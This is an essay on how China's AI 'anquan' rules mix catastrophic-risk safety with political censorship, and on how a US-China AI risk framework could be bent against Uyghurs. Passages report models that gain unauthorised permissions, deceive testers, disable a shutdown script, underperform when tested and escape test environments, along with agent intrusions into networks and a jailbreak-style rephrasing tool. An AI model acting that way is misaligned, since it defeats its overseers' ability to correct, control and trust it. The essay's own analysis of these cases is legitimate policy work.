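English speakers usually distinguish AI safety (preventing accidents) from AI security (stopping attackers). Chinese has one word for both, *anquan*. Chinese officials also speak of political and ideological *anquan*, by which they largely mean protecting the Communist Party's hold on power. A Chinese rule on AI *anquan* can therefore apply to a model that explains how to make a nerve agent, one that leaks a patient's records and one that drafts a leaflet against the party.

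Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security". In April 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services, which produce text, images, audio or video. The standard's own English title uses the phrase "Basic security requirements". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly used "safety" in its translation because it judged that the standard mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems rather than sabotage. That reasoning fits much of the text, but a model's criticism of the Communist Party is not an accident in the ordinary sense.

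Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, used the word broadly in a September 2026 magazine article. He named six risks of AI, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, a Hong Kong news report. The first was that "hostile forces" would use deepfakes, machine-written posts and automated accounts to spread political rumours and so threaten China's political system and ideology. Cyberattacks came second and leaks of secrets third. Chen runs an intelligence service, so other officials may rank the risks differently.

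### The tests a model must pass

The binding text is the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as requiring companies to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Technical documents turn these duties into practical requirements, as Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains in discussing an earlier draft.

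The national standard took effect on 1 November 2025. It is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and supports their registration and testing. CSET is unsure how far officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as breach of copyright, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. Two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The other eight are violations of "socialist core values", the party's official list of virtues.

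Three of those eight are plainly political:

- inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system
- endangering national security and interests, or harming the national image
- inciting separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability

A fourth, promoting terrorism or extremism, covers content any government would object to, such as recruitment for al-Qaeda. But the appendix does not narrow the term "extremism", and officials in Xinjiang have counted beards and face veils as signs of it. Separatism is listed on the line above, so all of the "three evils" now count as AI safety risks. "False and harmful information" and "other content prohibited by laws" leave further room for political use.

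None of the 31 risks is specifically about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A tester could presumably fail an answer containing a nerve-agent recipe because it endangers national security or people's health. The standard also requires companies to check their models for backdoors and guard against malicious inputs, but these requirements mainly protect the model.

The tests use three banks of questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the first, which holds 2,000 or more, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must contain none of the 31 risks. They draw at least 300 from the second, made up of questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. They draw another 300 from the third, made up of questions it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent.

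The second test matters because a model could pass the first while giving a forbidden answer to every plainly political question. The first bank needs at least 50 questions on each core-values risk, so the three plainly political risks could account for as few as 150 of its 2,000 questions, or 7.5 per cent. A model that failed only those would score about 92.5 per cent and pass. In the second bank, the same three risks make up at least 60 of 500 questions, or 12 per cent, so a model that answered them all would refuse only about 88 per cent of the bank and fail. Testers can also make either bank more political, because the minimums leave them free to choose many of the questions.

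### Three questions about Xinjiang

The standard sets the categories and leaves the wording to the testers, so the three questions here are invented.

If a user asks for a leaflet urging people in Xinjiang to campaign peacefully for independence, a compliant model must refuse, because the request falls under inciting separatism, a category that does not require violence. To ensure such refusals, the company must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each core-values risk, and update it weekly. It can also train the model on examples of requests to decline. If the user keeps trying, the company must at some point suspend the service. Companies must also report extremist content under the Counterterrorism Law, so a persistent user might face consequences beyond losing access.

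The model must answer questions about ethnicity and customs, including Uyghur wedding customs, as well as China's political system, history, beliefs and image. This limits censorship, since a company that blocked the word "Uyghur" could fail the third test.

A question about OHCHR's conclusions on detention in Xinjiang falls between these two cases and is harder to handle. A tester could reasonably put it in the must-answer bank because it concerns ethnicity and China's image. But an accurate answer, that OHCHR found the detentions arbitrary, could count as harming the national image. The company therefore takes a risk whether the model refuses or answers truthfully. Its safest course is to train the model to give Beijing's own account, which passes both tests but misinforms the user.

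OHCHR's findings may also be missing from the model's training data. Before collecting text from a website, a company must sample it, and it may not use the site if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means content with any of 29 of the 31 risks. A news site run by Uyghur exiles would almost certainly exceed that limit. A model trained on the remaining text can omit the camps from its answers without refusing any questions. *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, CSET's translation of the draft companion standard on training data, includes a note that "safety" in the standard covers censoring criticism of party rule and unflattering portrayals of China.

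### From weapons to ideology in one framework

The dangers missing from the standard's list appear in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, writes the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator and chief online censor. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a governance "toolbox" rather than hard law. A company that fails the standard's tests can be denied registration, but the framework has no comparable pass mark.

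TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) already mixed different kinds of risk. *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, groups "cognitive warfare" (an adversary's manipulation of a population's beliefs) with cyberattacks and loss of control.

The second version, of September 2025, went further on catastrophic risk. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of openly released models, alongside the party's "unwavering focus" on information content. It quotes a warning about the spread of knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and a worry that AI will unsettle the social order by changing traditional views on employment, fertility and education. China Daily (2025) reported a commentary on the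 CAC's website by Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who wrote that the framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

The third version appeared on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that gain permissions without authorisation, hide their abilities and deceive the people testing them. It cites industry reports of one model that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of others that deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test. It also says that self-improving AI may develop faster than people can predict or control. Safety researchers in London or San Francisco would recognise these concerns.

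They would be more surprised to find American export controls on the list. TC260 treats "unilateral" controls that cut off supplies of chips and software as a safety risk inherent in AI, in the same section as stolen model weights and faulty components. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean analysis in OhmyNews, reports that the third version also covers illegal information that threatens the state's ideological security, and that its principles of trustworthy AI include a right not to be forced to take sides.

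| Kind of risk | In the 2025 standard | In the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers any government would recognise | Promotion of terrorism | Knowledge of weapons of mass destruction, automated cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Ordinary harms to users and others | Discrimination, defamation, breaches of privacy and copyright | False answers, bias, leaks of personal data |
| Political content | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image | Threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare" |

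The risks in the middle row cause little disagreement. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, which covers an earlier version of the standard's requirements, notes that risks such as algorithmic bias and copyright infringement are widely recognised internationally.

"Safety" in these texts is therefore at least as broad as "terrorism" was in Beijing's usage. But the AI texts mostly list political content openly and separately, so a foreign official can see which line of a standard is about separatism. Beijing's terrorism figures came with no such breakdown.

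Some items combine the two. TC260 warns that attackers can insert malicious instructions to get a model past its "safety guardrails" and make it produce illegal information. Under Chinese law, such information could be a recipe for a poison or an appeal for Uyghur independence, and much the same defences would stop both, so a foreign reader can't tell from a company's report of better guardrails which requests they block.

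### What Chinese models refuse

Experiments suggest that the political rules affect what models do. Pan and Xu (2026), cited by Liu and colleagues, found that Chinese models refuse politically sensitive requests substantially more often than models developed elsewhere. This could just mean that Chinese companies are cautious, so Liu and colleagues designed experiments to separate caution from politics.

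They tested ten models from the United States, China and the open-weight community, which publishes models for anyone to download. In one experiment they made the same requests but set them in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. General caution would not explain this, because helping to organise a march is equally risky or harmless in an invented country.

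In another experiment, the researchers varied whether a request would help people act together and whether it supported or opposed the government. Chinese models reacted more strongly to the potential for collective action than to the political stance. They refused requests to mobilise people more often, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors often left harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that could bring people onto the streets. The models were less selective than those censors and also refused some criticism that would not have helped anyone organise.

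Refusals are also an incomplete measure. When the researchers wrote in Chinese, the models tended to deflect the question instead of openly declining it, so a user might not realise that the model had withheld anything. The models that refused most often were not the hardest to trick, so a high refusal rate does not show that a company controls its model well.

The study cannot show that the Interim Measures caused these patterns. Chinese and American models differ in training data and design as well as in the law that governs them, and the overall gap between the two countries depended on which models the researchers included. The comparison between settings is stronger evidence because it holds the model constant. But it compares China with other places rather than Xinjiang with the rest of China, so it does not show whether models handle questions about Uyghurs worse than other Chinese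 political questions. It also does not show how models behave in the Uyghur language. The national standard requires test questions in every language a service supports, so a company that added Uyghur would have to test for separatism in that language too.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), an earlier study comparing refusals across languages and regions, found a similar pattern in questions about politicians. Chinese companies' models refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. But Qwen and DeepSeek, two of these models, refused most often in Arabic. That would fit with a tendency to deflect questions in Chinese rather than refuse them, though the study also counted some answers as refusals when a model did not know the politician.

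Models from other countries also refused questions. Two Russian models had very high refusal rates in Russian, and the American models Claude and GPT refused most often in Chinese. Google's Gemini refused more than most models in every language because of its safety filters. A refusal alone is therefore poor evidence of state censorship, and a model treating its own country differently is better evidence.

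### Chinese work on catastrophic risk

Beijing's concern about dangerous AI is more than a pretext for censorship. In April 2026 the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin met Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other foreign researchers at the Royal Society in London. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports that they signed a joint statement on cyberattacks and the misuse of biology, warning that within a year groups with little technical skill might be able to carry out some attacks that only states can manage now. It was the fifth such meeting since 2023, and it has no obvious use for censorship at home.

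Officials have also begun to make rules. In May 2026 the CAC, the state economic planner and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. It names "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, which draws on Reuters. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from agents' improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision. China is also drafting a mandatory national standard for agents, which Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, called the first in the world. Tse thinks Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over how to describe and rank them.

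Rules for agents are better evidence than diplomatic statements because Chinese companies have to spend money to follow them. Ten days before Washington and Beijing announced talks on AI risk, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, listed AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over agents as risks China shares with the United States, the same concerns the foreign scientists named (China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026)).

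China's capacity to test for these dangers is less certain. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's technical centre admitted in a state media report, CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. Another official described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Beijing has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which the American company Anthropic has advocated.

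### Whether different bodies do the two jobs

A foreign government has some grounds to hope it can work with the scientists and avoid the censors. Yao and Zhang do not run the keyword libraries, and a laboratory can study whether models deceive their testers without taking a position on Xinjiang. China also set up an AI Safety and Development Network to deal with foreign safety institutes, though Geopolitechs expected a new international organisation to replace it as Beijing's main vehicle for AI safety.

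Largely the same regulators handle both political content and the risk of losing control of AI. TC260 administers the standard that bans separatist content and also writes the framework that warns of deceptive models. Foreign officials who discuss loss of control with the CAC are talking to the body that oversees online censorship. The CAC directs the framework and helped issue the policy on agents, and one of its senior officials, Wang Lihong, warned on 1 September 2026 about advanced models that escape their test environments and attack real systems.

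The drafters also overlap. The organisations that drafted the national standard include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tsinghua University and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, the ministry that issued the Uyghur wanted lists. One named drafter, Wang Yingchun, is probably the Shanghai researcher who wrote about humanity's survival. This overlap does not make the technical work insincere, since a country's few experts in a new field often sit on several committees. But a foreign partner cannot assume that only the people who study weapons will use a test or a list of dangerous requests that it shares.

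### Political conditions in the United States

American policy has also set political conditions on what models produce. In July 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that met principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts answers. It is reasonable to ask a model to be neutral, but the requirement becomes a political test if an administration can decide which views are neutral. The order could also affect the models the public uses, because a company may prefer to sell everyone the same one.

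The order is still much narrower than the Chinese rules, because it covers only what the government buys. An American company that ignores it may lose federal contracts but can still offer the public a model that criticises Trump, whereas a Chinese company cannot lawfully offer the Chinese public a model that argues for Uyghur independence.

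## Which parts of a shared AI safety framework could be bent

By late November 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but they had not said publicly what counts as an incident. In counterterrorism cooperation, the word "terrorist" and the exchange of information about people gave Beijing more to use against Uyghurs than cargo inspections did. An AI framework could include elements like any of these, so its effect on dissent will depend on which ones the two governments adopt and how they define them.

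### What the two governments have agreed

The Biden administration held the first formal talks with China on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The results were modest, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, recalls in Mint, an Indian newspaper, that this short statement took more than a year to negotiate.

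Donald Trump and Xi revived the talks in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese spokesman said the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not yet formally announced it, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, but the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already described it on television.

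On 20 September Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he kept American controls on chip exports out of the discussion. China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during that month's trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). A few days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel.

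Their published texts are short and nearly identical. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese version. The last row of the table dates from November and is based on spoken remarks.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits |
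| Incident channel | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI-related incidents" |
| Military AI | No "major military operation" without a human involved | AI should remain "under human control" |

"SI" stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said what each side would have to report. Neither government has said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

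Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him hoping to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. He then put it more narrowly, saying AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The difference could matter a great deal in a war, but VOA found that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. The Chinese words in the table come from Xinhua's report of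 what Xi told Trump, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) sets beside Bessent's account. Xi's phrase is broader and does not mention the military.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, said the next round would take place on 27 November.

Six elements could go into a shared framework.

| Element | Status in late November 2026 | Nearest counterterrorism precedent |
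|---|---|---|
| Shared risk terms | Proposed by Chinese experts | The word "terrorist" and the ETIM listing |
| Incident reports | Channel agreed, rules unpublished | Intelligence on suspects |
| Keeping models from non-state actors | Raised by Bessent | Asset freezes and wanted lists |
| Testing before release | Exchange of practice expected | Container inspection |
| Transfer of safety tools | Discussed by researchers | Olympic security equipment |
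| International body | Proposed by Xi, opposed by Washington | The UN 1267 sanctions committee |

The Shenzhen understanding has no close precedent and would be hard to misuse at home. Because it covers military operations, it also would not protect people from domestic uses of AI, such as police picking out suspects in Xinjiang.

Published arguments about the talks are mostly about accidents, espionage and competition. Unless attributed to a named person, the comparisons with counterterrorism and the domestic misuses described below are inferences from the earlier record and each country's rules.

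### Shared risk terms

Governments that warn each other about dangerous AI need to understand each other's terms. A Chinese scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommends narrower work, including a dialogue on terminology. She worries that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. A think tank tied to China's Ministry of State Security has also proposed shared risk terms. The ministry's head lists political rumours as the first danger of AI, so the proposal's origin is a reason to read any draft closely, though not to reject it.

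The easiest way to bend a shared term is through translation. If an English text promises cooperation on "AI safety" and the Chinese text says *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, American officials may have runaway agents in mind while Chinese officials also include separatist posts, without either side lying about what it signed.

The two governments have already agreed on one phrase that they read differently. After the May summit, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the American and Chinese accounts and found that the two sides meant different things by it, which she calls a "mutually useful ambiguity". Such ambiguity can be useful in a communiqué, but an official deciding whether to send an alert needs to know what the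 words cover.

An American definition would let Beijing say abroad that Washington recognises the same danger, though Beijing does not need one to censor anyone. Well-meaning Americans could supply the wording. Sullivan's article lists "disinformation campaigns that destabilize governments and societies" among the threats that terrorists could pose to both countries. He plainly does not mean Uyghurs who describe the camps, but Beijing could apply the phrase to them if it entered a joint text.

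An American administration could also exploit a vague term. An agreed category such as "ideological manipulation" would give officials a security argument for extending Trump's 2025 order on "woke AI" beyond the models that federal agencies buy. American courts would probably stop much of this because the Constitution protects speech, but Uyghurs in Xinjiang have no comparable court to turn to.

The best protection would be to define each term by something observable, such as entry into a computer system without permission, physical damage or help with a named type of weapon. Both language versions should give examples of what each term excludes. Beijing's handling of "super intelligence" suggests that a government can accept a partner's term without adopting it. China's Foreign Ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept writing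 "artificial intelligence". That was more careful than the US Treasury's handling of Beijing's casualty figures in 2002.

### Incident reports

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the two countries could run an incident channel, both governments would have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree when to notify each other and assign technical staff to do it. He thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.

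Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. A report of a deliberate attack usually accuses somebody, so it is easier to misuse than an accident report, which can describe a machine without accusing anyone.

#### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose an agent built on an American company's model escapes from a test and enters a Chengdu hospital's network, and doctors lose access to their patients' records. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, gave VOA much the same example, and recent events make it plausible. In July nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

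The company detects the intrusion and tells the American government, which alerts Beijing. The alert includes the time, the network addresses the agent used and a way to shut it out, but it does not need to identify any person. The American government also tells Beijing that nobody ordered an attack, which may be the most valuable part of the alert. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, warns that governments that distrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation.

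The follow-up is riskier. Beijing could reasonably ask for the company's records to check the American account. Complete server logs might contain the names, payment details and questions of thousands of customers unconnected to the hospital. Chinese police could search the logs for Uyghur exiles, who might have relatives in Xinjiang. The Uyghur detainees at Guantánamo said that American officials had handed over similar files about them and their families.

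Washington could also seek more than safety information if a Chinese company's agent entered an American hospital. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, argued in July that talks on AI help Americans understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This kind of espionage is different from censorship, but it gives Chinese officials a good reason to report as little as they can. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

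Limiting the channel to technical data would partly solve both problems. A government that wanted somebody's name would have to make a separate legal request, which the other government could refuse. This would slow investigators somewhat, but a hospital can block an intruder without knowing who the company's other customers are.

#### Posts about Xinjiang

Suppose an exile association in Munich uses an American model to write thousands of Chinese-language posts about the UN human rights office's findings on detention in Xinjiang. Automated accounts spread the posts, and some people in China pass them on. Beijing sends an alert about an AI-driven campaign to destabilise the region and asks Washington to have the association's account closed and its users identified.

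Under Chinese rules this is an AI *anquan* problem. It might also fit the American proposal, which Stan describes as an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. If each government decides for itself what counts, Beijing can classify a leaflet as a threat.

Washington would presumably refuse, since nobody has broken into anything and the posts are accurate. Beijing could still benefit by announcing that it had warned the Americans through an agreed channel and been ignored, then citing the warning when it asked another government to act against the exiles. An American official might also forward the complaint to the company "for information", and the company might close the account to avoid trouble, removing the posts even though no American official had decided they were dangerous.

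The case becomes harder if the exiles add a fabricated video of police shooting a crowd. Anger over real killings led to the Urumqi riot of July 2009, but a convincing fake could also lead to deaths. Washington would certainly complain if Chinese accounts spread one before an American election. Beijing would therefore have a legitimate complaint, but it could publish its evidence and report the accounts to the platform. A channel for urgent warnings is a poor place to settle whether a video is real, and its officials would have to judge political speech every time they tried.

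A threshold based on what an AI system did to other systems, or on physical harm it directly caused, would cover the hospital case and exclude the posts. It would also exclude some real influence campaigns. That seems acceptable, because governments can expose a fake in other ways, while exiles have little defense against a secret accusation.

### Keeping models from non-state actors

Bessent said in May that Washington and Beijing would set up a "protocol", particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. He had reason to worry, because that spring the American company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release so that hackers could not exploit it. By September Bessent was speaking more specifically about cyber and biological weapons capabilities spreading to non-state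 actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

The term "non-state actor" covers al-Qaeda and criminal gangs, but also universities, newspapers and the World Uyghur Congress. Of the six elements, this one could most easily lead to new versions of the terrorist lists, because a government that wants to keep a model from certain actors has to name them.

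If the two sides exchanged names of dangerous users, Beijing could submit the exile associations on its 2003 terrorist list. An American company that accepted the names might cut these groups off from tools they use to translate testimony or search satellite images. Beijing's own censors cannot block that access, and Beijing cannot now order an American company to do so. An American administration could likewise press companies to drop protest groups it considered extremist, and present the request as part of an international commitment.

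A company can keep terrorists away from a dangerous model by verifying every customer's identity, but its records then link each query to a named person. Chinese police would find those records useful even if no foreign government gave them any names.

Restricting capabilities is safer than sharing a blacklist. A company could refuse to give anyone detailed help with nerve agents and let only vetted researchers use its strongest cyber tools, all without exchanging names. If the governments did exchange names, each should come with evidence that a court could assess. In Huzaifa Parhat's case, American officials could not produce such evidence for ETIM's alleged ties to al-Qaeda.

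Even restrictions on capabilities would have uneven effects. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish models that anyone can download, so a strict rule against access by non-state actors could stop them from publishing their strongest ones. Chinese officials would notice that such a rule benefits American companies that sell access to closed models.

### Testing before release

The exchange Bessent described most resembles container inspection, where officials used technical criteria to look for a danger both sides recognised. Testing whether a model can help make a virus more infectious produces no information about Uyghurs, and Beijing could not easily adapt the test to collect any.

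Methods for testing refusals are easier to repurpose. A laboratory might develop a program that rephrases a forbidden request in thousands of ways until the model answers. The same program can test whether a model will help with poisons or criticize the Communist Party, depending on the list of questions it is given. China's national standard already supplies the categories for a list of political questions. Better methods would help Beijing find the political answers that its current tests miss.

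That gain would probably be modest, because Chinese companies employ able engineers who can read the published research. Washington would also gain little politically from Chinese methods, although it could add "ideological neutrality" tests to any American approval process and describe the whole process as a safety measure.

A joint statement may be more useful to Beijing than a joint method. In a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri sensibly proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. But if they agreed only that developers must pass "safety tests", Beijing could present its whole registration system, including the political questions, as an example of the agreed practice. The statement should therefore name the dangers it covers, and companies should report results for each danger separately, because a single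 pass mark would not show whether a model had become better at refusing to help people build bombs or at refusing to answer questions about history.

American customs officers could open a suspicious container in Los Angeles. Similarly, American researchers can repeat a test on their own computers if a Chinese model is available for anyone to download. They cannot do that with a closed model before its release, so each government would have to rely on the other's word or on outside inspectors, and neither is likely to admit foreign inspectors soon.

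### Safety tools

Shared tools could include software that watches an agent for signs of deception, filters that block dangerous answers, and sealed environments for testing. As with the security equipment for the 2008 Olympics, the risk depends on whether the police could also use a tool against dissidents.

Filters are the easiest part to redirect. An engineer trains a filter on examples of what it should catch, so the same program can learn to recognise instructions for making sarin or arguments for Uyghur independence. A good filter would help Beijing censor more precisely than crude keyword blocking, which can make a model refuse harmless questions that officials want it to answer. This would annoy ordinary users less, and they might notice the censorship less. An American administration could also retrain a filter, but it would have more trouble forcing companies to use it.

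Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, offer a way to sort such projects by whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. They conclude that rivals may be able to work together on shared protocols and on mechanisms for verifying what the other side is doing with AI.

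Their questions mainly concern harm between states. The counterterrorism record suggests also asking whether a tool would work equally well against a dissident. A sealed test environment would not, because it confines a program, and neither would a method for checking whether a data centre is running the computation its owner declared. A general filter would work equally well against a dissident. A government can refuse to hand over a finished filter, adapted and maintained by its makers, but refusal will have limited effect where researchers have already published the method.

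### An international body

Xi has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials said could be based in Shanghai. He said it could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). Beijing also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI.

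Such a body could give Beijing the kind of backing it got from the UN listing of ETIM, for instance by adopting a definition of "harmful information" that most members favoured. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that Xi has called for AI monitoring, early-warning and emergency response systems. These could be used to detect runaway agents or political rumours, depending on who defines what is harmful.

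Beijing would have allies in an international vote on a shared framework. In July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Those governments have good reasons to want a say in a technology that two countries dominate, but many will care more about cheap models than about speech in Xinjiang. In 2022 the UN Human Rights Council refused even to debate the detentions there, which suggests that an international vote would not reliably protect Uyghurs.

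Washington opposes the idea for other reasons. Michael Kratsios, who directs White House science policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Staying out preserves American freedom of action and, as a side effect, prevents Beijing from citing an American signature on a broad definition. But it also means that others will do the drafting. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk".

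Members could reduce the danger by limiting the body to a short list of physical and technical hazards and requiring it to publish its reasons for every finding. The UN sanctions committee's vague case against ETIM shows why the reasons matter.

### Safety talks inside trade talks

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first AI dialogue, and preparations for the second also took place under the trade consultations, according to UDN. This arrangement has advantages because both men have access to their presidents and neither runs a police force or an intelligence service.

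It also makes definitions part of the same negotiations as tariffs. Washington announced the ETIM listing while preparing for a summit, and a negotiator who needed something to offer could likewise see a sentence about "destabilising" AI content as a minor concession. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce had been extended by only two months. No report shows that either side has proposed such a sentence. The danger is an inference from how Washington behaved when listing a Uyghur group was an easy concession.

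Involving technical staff would help. At Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent a team of technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says this mismatch led the discussions into politics and trade. Engineers are more likely than political officials to ask what a detector is supposed to detect, though they will not necessarily defend free speech.

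### Supporters, sceptics and Chinese critics

Most supporters want very little at first. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argued before the May summit that the two sides should build a common understanding without trying to negotiate specific outcomes. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that a conversation about risk was "the low-hanging fruit". Sullivan wants sustained talks between senior officials, but he concedes that AI is much harder to verify than missiles. Inspectors can count warheads, whereas the same AI model may both speed up medical research and help somebody build a weapon.

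A framework with modest aims is harder to misuse, because talks alone produce no blacklist, but it also does little for safety. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most the relationship will allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Semafor found other sceptics who thought a dialogue could backfire, and reported that the disagreement did not follow party lines.

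Chinese critics suspect Washington's motives. A November China Daily editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), supported the talks but accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting high-tech exports to China.

Other commentators quoted by Asia Times said the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They also predicted even tighter controls.

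The second prediction was right. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

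The safety concern may still be sincere, because a government can fear runaway agents and also want to win. Beijing likewise had real militants to worry about when it called peaceful exiles terrorists. A better test of Washington's sincerity is whether it accepts rules that burden American companies. So far Trump has been reluctant, although Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he told Fox News after Shenzhen that both he and Xi wanted regulations.

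### Where the comparison is weak

ETIM was a Uyghur organisation, so its listing cast suspicion on other Uyghurs. Warnings about loss of control, such as a report that a model disabled its shutdown script, cast suspicion on the model rather than on an ethnic group. The counterterrorism comparison is therefore of little relevance to cooperation on the behaviour of AI systems, and much more relevant to measures aimed at users or at what they write.

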